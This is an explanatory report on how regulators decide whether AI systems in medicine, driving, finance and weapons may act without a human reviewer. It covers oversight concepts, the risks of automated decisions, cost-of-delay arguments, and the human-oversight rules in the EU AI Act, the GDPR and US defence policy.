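# Regulating AI systems that act without a human in the loop

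## What it means to take the human out of the loop

Many AI systems advise a person, who then decides. Some now renew a prescription, steer a car or refuse a loan before anyone has reviewed the decision. This is commonly called taking the human "out of the loop", where the loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, makes a decision and acts on it. A company that wants to run such a system in medicine, transport or finance often needs permission, because the rules in those fields assume that a qualified person makes the decision.

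The phrase "human in the loop" is older than present AI systems and is used inconsistently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the system. An expert group later used the phrase in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), defining it as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system" (quoted by the law firm Kramer Levin in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). This definition requires only that a person be able to intervene, so it covers both a doctor who must sign every prescription and a doctor who could stop one but doesn't have to review any. A regulator needs to distinguish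 between these two cases.

### One prescription, three arrangements

A patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for three years might ask an online service for another 90 days' supply when her prescription runs out. Software would confirm her identity, check the pharmacy records, ask about side effects and other medicines, and determine that a renewal is appropriate.

With a human in the loop, a doctor must approve the software's conclusion before a prescription renewal reaches the pharmacy, so the patient waits if the doctor is away. With a human on the loop, the software sends renewals by itself while a doctor watches them on a screen and can step in. The renewals continue even when the doctor is away. The system acts alone when a renewal takes effect and no person has reviewed that particular renewal, even if a doctor later reads a sample of the month's cases.

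The lunch test is an informal version of a distinction that Baum and Laux (2026) draw more exactly in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution; they call this a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or change them; they call this a switch. Suppose the software holds each renewal for ten minutes and then sends it unless the doctor objects. Baum and Laux argue that this differs in kind from an approval button, and they are surely right, because the renewal goes out if the doctor does nothing, whereas with an approval button it would not. The two arrangements still look very similar, and a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 puts them on neighbouring levels.

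A system with a human on the loop can still make some decisions alone. A doctor who watches 400 renewals an hour will review some and miss the rest, which the system decides alone. A regulator therefore learns little from hearing that a service has a human on the loop unless the company also says what share of decisions that person examines.

### Four things people call oversight

"Human oversight" is a looser term still. People use it for at least four activities:

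- Approving each decision. The doctor signs every renewal before it goes out.
- Watching and interrupting. The doctor follows renewals as they happen and can stop one before it takes effect.
- Auditing afterwards. The doctor reads past renewals, or a sample of them, and has the software corrected if it made mistakes.
- Setting the limits in advance. Before the service opens, someone decides that it may renew blood-pressure tablets but never opioids, for 90 days at most, and only where a clinician has already prescribed the drug.

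Baum and Laux treat watching, auditing and limit-setting as forms of on-the-loop involvement that differ in timing. For a regulator, it is more useful to reserve "on the loop" for live watching, because only approval and live watching can protect the patient whose renewal is wrong. Audits and limits protect other patients by changing how the system handles later cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise notes that oversight through setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance scales, but reveals individual harm late. How much the delay matters depends on the harm. An auditor who finds a wrong dose within the week can often still phone the patient, but studying the recording of a collision can only help protect other pedestrians.

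Whether a person is approving a system's decisions or auditing them depends on whether she sees them before they take effect, and elapsed time is a poor guide to that. If a week's prescription renewals wait in a queue until a doctor looks through them on Friday, she can still stop a bad one. If they went out on Monday, she is only auditing them, even if she reads them soon afterward.

Different people usually handle different kinds of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes hospital software that looks for bleeding in head scans. The paper separates real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, such as a developer noticing that accuracy has drifted and retraining the model. It also includes a compliance layer, in which a hospital officer can order that retraining based on patient reports.

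A system can operate without a person approving each decision and still be subject to other forms of human control. If the renewal service no longer requires a doctor's signature, a doctor can still watch the screen, a team can still audit a sample every month, and the list of permitted drugs still limits what the software can do. Baum and Laux give the harder case of a car's automatic emergency braking. Nobody approves the braking or could interrupt it in time, but people can still set the trigger distance, perhaps within a range fixed by law, and revise it after looking at how the cars behave. A request to take the human out of the loop is therefore nearly always a request to remove one human activity, and the regulator's first practical job is to find out which others would remain and who would do them.

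The reverse arrangement is more worrying. A service may keep the signature but have no audit, vague limits, and a doctor who clicks "approve" all day. Baum and Laux deny that such a doctor oversees anything, and they think a well-run switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. They argue from definitions, with little measurement, so abolishing signatures on that basis would be a mistake. By contrast, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect.

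Both positions depend on whether the reviewer can and does change decisions. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to change the individual decision. The EDPS describes a case in which these conditions were in doubt. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Even a reviewer with time and authority may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS concludes that if people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were operating autonomously. On that view, some services that require a human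 signature already operate autonomously, and granting an application to remove the signature would change less than it appears to.

### The terms of a permission

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence others can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company's own confidence is not enough. Assurance also goes out of date. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) cites drifting performance and frequent model updates as reasons why approving a system once is often weak oversight.

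Operating limits are the conditions, users and tasks for which a regulator has approved a system. In driving, engineers call these limits the operational design domain. Documenting the limits does not ensure that the system stays within them. The EDPS cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and argues that systems need built-in safeguards against operating beyond their intended function.

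The comparator is what the regulator judges the system against. The same prescription renewal software might fall short of a careful doctor with the full medical record open, match an average doctor, and do much better than no doctor. The choice of comparator can decide the outcome before any testing starts, so it mattered that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared an automated renewal pilot with the way American clinicians routinely decide renewals.

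An acceptance criterion is the result that a system must reach to be permitted. It is fixed before testing because anyone who has already seen the results can usually find a threshold that the system passes. For the renewal service, the criterion might be that it makes harmful renewals no more often than the clinic's own doctors do, over a number of cases that the regulator sets beforehand.

### Who decides

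No single kind of body decides these cases. At least five have a claim, and each has power over a different thing.

| Body | What it has power over | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Product regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Products, including medical software | Is the renewal software a medical device, and is it safe and effective? |
| Professional licensing board | People who practise a profession | Is renewing a prescription the practice of medicine, and may software do it? |
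| Data protection authority | The use of personal data | Does a person have real influence on the decision about this patient? |
| Financial supervisor | Banks, insurers and their conduct | Can the bank justify and answer for a loan that its software refused? |
| State sandbox office | Temporary exemptions from named rules | Which rule blocks the service, and what supervision will replace it? |

In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates medical technology while the states oversee medical professionals, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). These powers overlap for software that renews prescriptions, because it resembles both a medical technology and a medical professional. The company behind the Utah pilot considers its system part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state oversight, but some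 experts think it has moved into the FDA's jurisdiction.

A regulatory sandbox temporarily exempts a company from specified rules so that it can test a product in real conditions under supervision. This does not remove the difficulty. Utah's sandbox office explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it cannot grant an exemption without the agency that regulates the industry concerned. A state also cannot exempt anyone from federal law, so a state waiver does not automatically make an unproven medical tool lawful at the federal level, as the legal scholar Sara Gerke points out in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*.

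Data protection authorities start from the person affected rather than the product. In *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, treats meaningful human intervention as keeping a decision outside the European rule on decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company that removes its human reviewer may therefore become subject to that rule. Financial supervisors often have no separate approval process for software. The Royal Statistical Society observes that regulators in many sectors regulate the outcomes of processes that use AI rather than directly regulating its use.

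Oversight can have gaps as well as overlaps. The Royal Statistical Society finds that in British health research, the data protection regulator, the research ethics authority, the medical device regulator and National Health Service bodies each have their own role, but none is responsible for assessing how reliably the AI systems in that research behave.

### The answers available

A regulator can refuse an application, but the present arrangement then continues, along with any harm it causes, such as patients running out of tablets while they wait for an appointment.

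A regulator can require a person to approve each decision. For example, the software prepares a prescription renewal and a doctor signs it. This takes up the doctor's time, which is often what the applicant hoped to save, and it improves safety only to the extent that the doctor catches errors.

Regulation can permit a system to act alone within limits. For example, it might handle prescriptions only for certain drugs and patients, without changing the dose, and refer everything else to a doctor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favours this kind of mixture, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. The handover is the weak point because, as the EDPS warns, automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities. A system may therefore fail to refer a case that needs a doctor.

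A regulator can also permit a system to act without a human in stages. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a doctor first approves every prescription renewal, later reviews renewals after they have gone out, and finally reviews only a sample. Practitioners seem to expect this path. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all considered a human in the loop the current default, and many anticipated a move to a human on the loop. One described gradually removing the human in the energy industry as confidence builds. But confidence grows with familiarity as well as with evidence, so the value of staged permission depends on the results the company must show before each step.

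These options can be combined. The order of the questions used to choose among them matters, because an early answer can make later work pointless. For instance, if a statute requires a doctor's signature, no test result is enough to authorise the service until someone with the authority changes or waives the statute.

1. What harm does the regulator fear from saying yes, and what harm continues if it says no?
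2. Does the law require a person to make or approve this decision, and who can alter that requirement?
3. Where a person reviews the decisions now, how many of the system's errors does that person catch?
4. What is the comparator, what acceptance criterion follows from it, and how much evidence would show that the system meets it?
5. Does the company's safety case hold up? A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.
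6. Should human review end at once or in stages, and what result justifies each step?
7. Once the system is running, who monitors it, who can stop it, and who answers for the harm it does?
8. Can anyone write down the limits of the task? For prescription renewals the answer is yes. For a general-purpose agent that takes on whatever its user asks, it may be no, and then the regulator cannot answer the questions about evidence and safety in the same way.

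## Why regulators are reluctant to remove the human

Regulators who want to keep a human reviewer have six main reasons. Nobody can fully specify what a learned system should do or properly inspect its reasoning. A fault in the system repeats in every copy. Real cases drift away from the test cases, updates change the product after approval, and it is unclear who is responsible for harm. All six are true to some degree, but they support different remedies. Incomplete specification and repeated faults can justify keeping a person to approve each decision. Hidden reasoning, drift and updates mostly justify better testing, and responsibility for harm is a matter for the law.

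The nuclear industry has produced one of the most detailed recent accounts of these problems. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from Adelard, a consultancy that belongs to NCC Group. The report advises the ONR but does not set its policy. A single nuclear failure can be catastrophic, so conclusions about reactors may be too strict to apply to blood-pressure tablets.

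### No specification, and no view of the reasoning

Engineers normally check safety software against a specification, which states what the software must do for every input. Adelard points out that companies use machine learning for tasks where nobody can write such a specification. If engineers could write one, they could program the software directly. Instead, they start from a broad requirement, such as finding the people in an image, and the training examples serve as the specification. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) calls this lack of a defined relation between input and output the "semantic gap".

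Testing fills only part of this gap. With ordinary software, a tester who has checked both ends of a range can usually infer what happens in between. Learned systems sometimes fail far from the boundaries a tester would think to check, so correct answers on two similar cases do not guarantee a correct answer on a third. Adelard concludes that learned components cannot yet match the reliability of conventional software except in the simplest applications.

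Doctors have no specification either. A licensing board examines a doctor on a sample of questions, requires supervised practice and infers the rest. This is a good argument for treating software the same way, but it is weakened by the fact that boards have long experience of how doctors who pass their exams later go wrong, and very little such experience with software.

A reviewer can make up for a missing specification if she can recognise a wrong answer, even though she could not have written the rule. This is a reason to keep her, but it is weaker when the system can produce only a few outputs, all of them safe. Adelard gives the example of a system that adjusts plant settings within a range where engineers have shown every combination to be safe. Prescription renewal comes close, because the software can only renew an unchanged dose or refer the patient to a doctor. But an unchanged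 dose can still harm a patient whose kidneys have deteriorated, so narrow limits reduce the need for a reviewer without always removing it.

Adelard is much less hopeful about systems that plan long sequences of actions. It would probably limit them to uses where every possible behaviour is safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space. It also recommends that regulators develop their methods on simpler systems first.

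Hidden reasoning is a separate problem, because a system can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Adelard describes software trained to find anomalies in X-ray images. If most of the positive examples came from one hospital, the software might instead learn to recognise the hospital's name printed on the images. It would then do well on test images from the same hospitals and fail elsewhere.

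Hidden reasoning is mainly a reason to test software in more varied settings, rather than to have a person check each answer. If the engineers cannot tell why the software reached its answer, a doctor with a minute per case cannot tell either. She can only do the task again herself, which takes the time the software was meant to save. A radiologist who approved reports one at a time might never connect a few odd misses with a name printed on the images, but a test on images from new hospitals would expose the fault quickly.

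### One fault in every copy

Suppose 1,000 clinicians each decide 100 prescription renewals, and each gets 1% of them wrong, independently and at random. One software system decides the same 100,000 renewals and also gets 1% wrong, but its errors all fall on the 1% of patients who take a particular second medicine.

| | 1,000 clinicians | One system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in 100,000 renewals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
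| Errors among the 1,000 patients on the second medicine | about 10 | 1,000 |
| Errors among the other 99,000 patients | about 990 | 0 |
| Chance that a second opinion repeats an error | 1% | 100%, if it comes from another copy |

An acceptance criterion based only on the average error rate cannot distinguish these two cases, even though a patient on the second medicine faces a 1% risk of error from the clinicians and a 100% risk from the software. The result of a trial also depends heavily on where the company runs it. The software would make no errors in a clinic with no such patients, however many cases the company tested, but it would get 20% of renewals wrong in a clinic where they made up a fifth of the patients.

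The example somewhat understates how often clinicians make the same mistakes, since they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. A shared software fault is also easier to correct than the scattered errors of 1,000 clinicians, because 1,000 identical errors form a pattern that an auditor can find and a single update can remove.

A software fault can affect thousands of vehicles, but an update can also correct them more reliably than an employer could retrain as many drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has experienced both. In some circumstances its cars stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The fault affected 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo had updated all of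 them by November 17, 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

The repair may have been incomplete, though. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported another violation on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining further incidents there from January 2026. When an update goes to every car, any flaw left in it affects the whole fleet.

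The software's repeated fault is the best reason to keep a reviewer, because she may make mistakes on different patients than the software does. If she missed only 1% of the 1,000 bad renewals in the example, 10 would reach patients, but all 1,000 would if she approved whatever the software proposed. The argument therefore depends on the share of bad renewals she catches, and a regulator who has not measured it does not know whether she protects patients at all.

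A second system could in principle provide the same independence, but Adelard warns that small changes in training, such as presenting the data in a different order, have unpredictable effects. Two systems trained on the same wrong data may also end up with the same fault.

### The approved system does not stay the same

Software can get worse even when its code stays the same. If the share of patients on the second medicine rises from 1% to 3%, the system's error rate triples. Engineers call such a change in the inputs "data drift". Adelard lists causes ranging from changes in how a plant operates to sensors that slowly degrade.

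A reviewer would have trouble noticing a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%, even if she spots every error. In 100 cases, she would expect one error before the change and three after it. But by chance alone, she would see three or more about 8% of the time before the change, and one or none about 20% of the time after it. An analyst who pooled all 100,000 cases would see errors rise from about 1,000 to about 3,000, an increase too large to be due to chance. Adelard adds that people who have found a system reliable may keep trusting it after it becomes less reliable.

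Drift is a reason to keep checking samples of decisions against the correct answers and to pool the results. Some developers also build detectors for unfamiliar inputs, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on them for now.

Updates are also a problem, because changing the training data or the model can alter the system's behaviour on every kind of case, including cases unrelated to the change. Earlier test results therefore apply only to the earlier version. A regulator may then have to choose between leaving a known fault in place during retesting and allowing a repair that nobody has fully tested. The choice is harder if the system keeps learning in use. Adelard thinks it infeasible in most cases to show that every change such a system might make would be safe.

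The Royal Statistical Society recommends that organisations have a defined method for testing whether a new model matches the old one before it goes live. Human approval could be a temporary part of testing. A clinic might bring back the doctor's signature for the first few weeks after a major update and drop it once the new version had met the original criterion. This temporary use gives no reason to keep the signature permanently.

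### Who answers for the harm

If a doctor signs a harmful prescription renewal, the patient knows whom to complain about, but if software sends it, the developer, the clinic that bought the software and the people who use it can all blame one another. Locherer and colleagues call the inability to hold anyone responsible for a dangerous outcome the "responsibility gap", and the difficulty of attaching legal consequences to whoever is responsible the "liability gap". They observe that when a system assists a person, people assume the human operator closes both gaps.

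Naming an operator does not make the system safer. Adelard notes that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for failures she may have had no practical way to detect. Responsibility requires an identifiable party that can correct the system and pay for the harm, and a doctor who signs 400 renewals an hour cannot do either. A legislature can assign responsibility more directly by making the company liable, or a regulator can make accepting liability a condition of the permission.

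Regulators may also fear that the public will forgive a person's mistake but not a machine's. Experiments only partly support this fear. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) described hypothetical crashes in which a car under the shared control of a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) found that participants judged the automation and its creators more harshly than a human who caused an equivalent crash.

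These findings are compatible, because participants in the first study blamed the machine less only when a human had also made a mistake. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, a human in the loop may shield a company from blame whether or not she protects anyone from harm. But both studies used imagined car crashes, so they are weak evidence about how patients would react to a wrong prescription.

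### What caution costs

People make mistakes too, and refusing to remove them from the loop does not prevent those mistakes. Crashes on American roads killed 39,345 people in 2024, about 108 a day, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. They work for Waymo and have an interest in faster adoption of automated driving, but the figure is a national statistic.

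The airbag is a useful precedent. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that airbag deployments had killed 320 people by the start of 2009, and an official estimate that frontal airbags saved 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017. The periods differ, so the numbers do not give an exact ratio, but a regulator who had insisted on an airbag that never killed anyone would have caused many more deaths than they prevented.

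Regulators have good reason to find this argument uncomfortable, because relatives can name the person whom an approved product killed, while people who die because of a delay rarely know that the delay was the cause. Some regulators have made the argument anyway. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, warned in 2016 that "if we wait for perfect, we'll be waiting for a very, very long time."

British nuclear operators must reduce risk to as low as is reasonably practicable. Even in this industry, Adelard accepts that AI could meet the test where it removes more risk than it adds. For example, a robot might spare a worker from exposure to radiation.

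The required human may also contribute little because of automation bias. The British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators warned in a 2024 joint paper, quoted by Adelard, that this bias could mean "human verification is effectively bypassed". Driving has a related problem. The monotony of supervising a partly automated car can wear down a driver's attention, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

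Adelard nevertheless considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for AI in nuclear operations. This is defensible where a missed error could be catastrophic and the operator has time to check, but it is harder to defend as a default for routine decisions where delay has serious drawbacks and nobody has measured what the reviewer catches.

### RAND's case for early release

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled American road deaths to estimate how many deaths would result from delaying driverless cars, and to work out when the cars should go on sale. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios.

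In the early scenario, consumers can buy driverless cars in 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and they account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved about 1.1 million lives. In the late scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 the cars have saved 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the early scenario.

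Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined, and in most of them it saved more in the short term too. But the scenarios were built on the same assumptions, so they can all be wrong together. The most important assumption was that cars improve mainly by driving, so that delaying release also delays improvement. In their full report, *The Enemy of Good*, they treated rapid improvement without wide deployment as implausible. Kalra also acknowledged that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome, and she suggested that the right moment for release lay between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a company that develops driverless vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

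Events have not followed either scenario. Consumers could not buy a fully driverless car in 2020, and Scanlon and colleagues report that companies still run such vehicles mainly in commercial fleets, on selected routes and in selected areas. Waymo's record also counts against the learning assumption. Its cars covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, roughly what Americans drive in eight minutes. IIHS found that over those miles they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same places. At least one company therefore got well past the 10% threshold without putting its cars into mass use.

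This weakens the claim that only wide release can make the cars safe. It does not justify waiting for near-perfection, because a regulator who had banned all driverless operation until then would have had no driverless miles to examine. It also does not show that the cars save lives on the scale Kalra and Groves modelled. They counted deaths, and at the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the distance Waymo covered.

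Commercial fleets also gave regulators an option missing from the two scenarios. A company that owns all its cars can limit them to a few cities, take them off the road in bad weather and update them together. Waymo did some of this in 2026, after finding that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. By April 20 it had installed an interim update in all of the nearly 3,800 affected vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

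Results from small fleets may not carry over to large ones. The New Republic's opinion article *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* notes that Waymo's driverless taxis have mostly not had to deal with snowstorms, hurricanes or rural areas with poor phone coverage. Results from Phoenix can support expanding the fleet there, but they are weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a Minnesota winter.

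## How laws decide when a human must decide

Some laws require a human decision-maker without mentioning one. The drafters of medical practice rules assumed that a licensed person would do the work, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work*, so software that diagnoses or prescribes can break those rules. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine used this kind of law to accuse Character Technologies of practising medicine without authorisation, according to *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. The board alleged that the company's chatbot "Emilie" had presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist.

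When a statute only implies that a human must review a decision, regulators have little to apply, because the statute doesn't define what the reviewer must know or how closely she must look. Lawmakers have tried to define both in newer laws, which differ on four points.

### The choices open to a rule-maker

Lawmakers can select the decisions to cover by subject, such as credit or dismissal, by how seriously they affect a person, or by outcome. In insurance, selecting by outcome usually means requiring a human only for refusals, since a patient who gets the scan she asked for has little reason to object. The same rule would protect the wrong patients in prescription renewal, because software that wrongly refuses a renewal usually sends the patient to a doctor, while software that wrongly grants one may give her a harmful drug.

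Human review can come before or after a decision takes effect. Review beforehand delays every case, including the ones the system got right, while review afterward is suitable only when the harm can be reversed. An insurer can fix a wrongly refused bill by paying it three months late, but approving a wrongly refused cancer scan three months late doesn't undo the delay for the patient.

The reviewer's qualifications matter too. If a law requires only "a human", a clerk can confirm a refusal that depends on a scan she cannot read. Lawmakers can require that the reviewer belong to a specific profession or, more generally, have competence and authority. Neither requirement achieves much if the employer gives the reviewer nine seconds per case.

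Lawmakers can also require human review only when the affected person asks for it. Suppose an insurer's software refuses 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly. If one in ten of the wrongly refused customers asks for a review, the reviewer can correct at most 50 errors. She has more time for each case than if she reviewed all 10,000, and customers may supply facts that the software lacked. But at least 450 wrong refusals still stand, and the customers who did not ask may be those least able to argue with an insurer.

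### The ability to oversee

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this work must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

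- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. An employer could use software that rejects 10,000 job applicants without anyone reading the rejections and still comply, provided that trained staff understood the software, watched for faults, and could reverse its rejections or stop it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, also reads the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, and his paper is mainly about contract penalties, but the article's text supports his reading.

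Article 14 does not seem to require a human to approve every decision. The overseer must be able to override the system "in any particular situation", which might suggest that she needs a chance to consider each case, but the article also lists reversing an output, which she can do after a decision has taken effect. The drafters also wrote an explicit approval rule for one kind of system, which they would not have needed if Article 14 already required approval everywhere.

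That rule covers remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Checking separately can catch many more false matches. If each checker misses 10% of them and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%, compared with 10% if the second checker always follows the first.

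The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments can therefore lift it for uses where a false match may lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Article 26(10) also bars police who search recorded footage from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggests that further analysis might establish whether the person was somewhere else. A second officer who only compared the same two faces would arguably add no evidence.

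The rest of Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If the system makes or assists decisions about people in the Annex III areas, the deployer must tell them it is being used. Inadequate training alone would probably have put the Polish job centres described earlier in breach of the oversight requirement.

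These duties do not yet apply because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on July 27, 2026. For the uses listed in Annex III, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The Act generally applies to older systems only if their design changes significantly, but the European Commission notes that providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

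### Why adding a reviewer does not lower the risk class

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, published on May 19, 2026, a company cannot avoid the AI Act's duties by having a person sign each decision. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, and software that ranks job applicants has the same purpose whether or not a person reviews its output. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so having it cannot also be a reason to treat a system as low-risk.

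The provider can still claim an exemption for a system that does only minor work within a listed use. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves something a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work. Human involvement can help show that a system meets one of these grounds. The exemption is never available if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them.

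The draft's employment examples show the difference between high-risk software and software that can be exempt. Software that reminds a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end, without evaluating the worker or suggesting a decision, can be exempt. Software that suspends an online tutor after three weeks of low ratings, and later closes her account permanently, is high-risk because it ends her working relationship with the platform. Software that sets drivers' pay at a ride-hailing company is also high-risk in the draft's example, where human oversight exists formally but appeals rarely change the outcome.

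A company also can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting its software into several parts. The European Commission treats linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it extends this to AI agents that coordinate their actions. For example, a company can't classify each step of an automated dismissal as harmless preparation.

The Commission's approach removes one incentive to hire people who merely click "approve". It does not ensure that the required overseers are competent. As Bauer points out, outsiders can more easily check whether a company assigned and trained an overseer than whether she can oversee the system. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

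### "Appropriate" judgment over weapons

The US Defense Department also requires that humans be able to exercise judgment, without requiring them to approve each action. Under the 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them, and it defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

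The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that the right level of judgment varies between weapons and settings, and that a person can exercise judgment without manually controlling the weapon. A commander might set limits in advance, as with prescription renewals, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a missile defence system. The system could then fire at incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each shot.

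The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or obtain further human input. Reviewers can test whether a weapon meets these requirements, which they can't do with the word "appropriate" alone. But the directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without new legislation. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

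### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected doesn't object.

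An organisation can automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Using health data or other sensitive data also requires either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases.

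A human reviewer with real influence over a decision takes it outside the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR, but does not change the system's risk class under the AI Act. A bank whose properly trained staff decide on loans with the help of a credit-scoring system could therefore be outside Article 22 and still have to meet all of Article 14 of the AI Act.

The GDPR also gives companies a reason to employ token reviewers, since a human signature might appear to take a decision outside the prohibition on certain solely automated decisions. European data protection authorities have long said that only meaningful human involvement counts. Cases are harder when one company produces a score and another acts on it.

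The Court of Justice considered such a case in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA replied in general terms and maintained that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

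The judgment focuses on what determined the outcome, so a bank employee's name on the letter is not enough to show that a human decided. It does not define how strongly the outcome must depend on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, but this could happen for two reasons. Bank staff might follow the score blindly, or they might read each file and reach the same conclusion because the score is usually right. To tell these apart, a regulator would have to look at what staff do when the score is wrong.

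### Britain's 2025 reform

Britain inherited Article 22 of the GDPR and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. For most personal data, an organisation can now take a significant decision by automated means without fitting it into one of the GDPR's three exceptions. It must still tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

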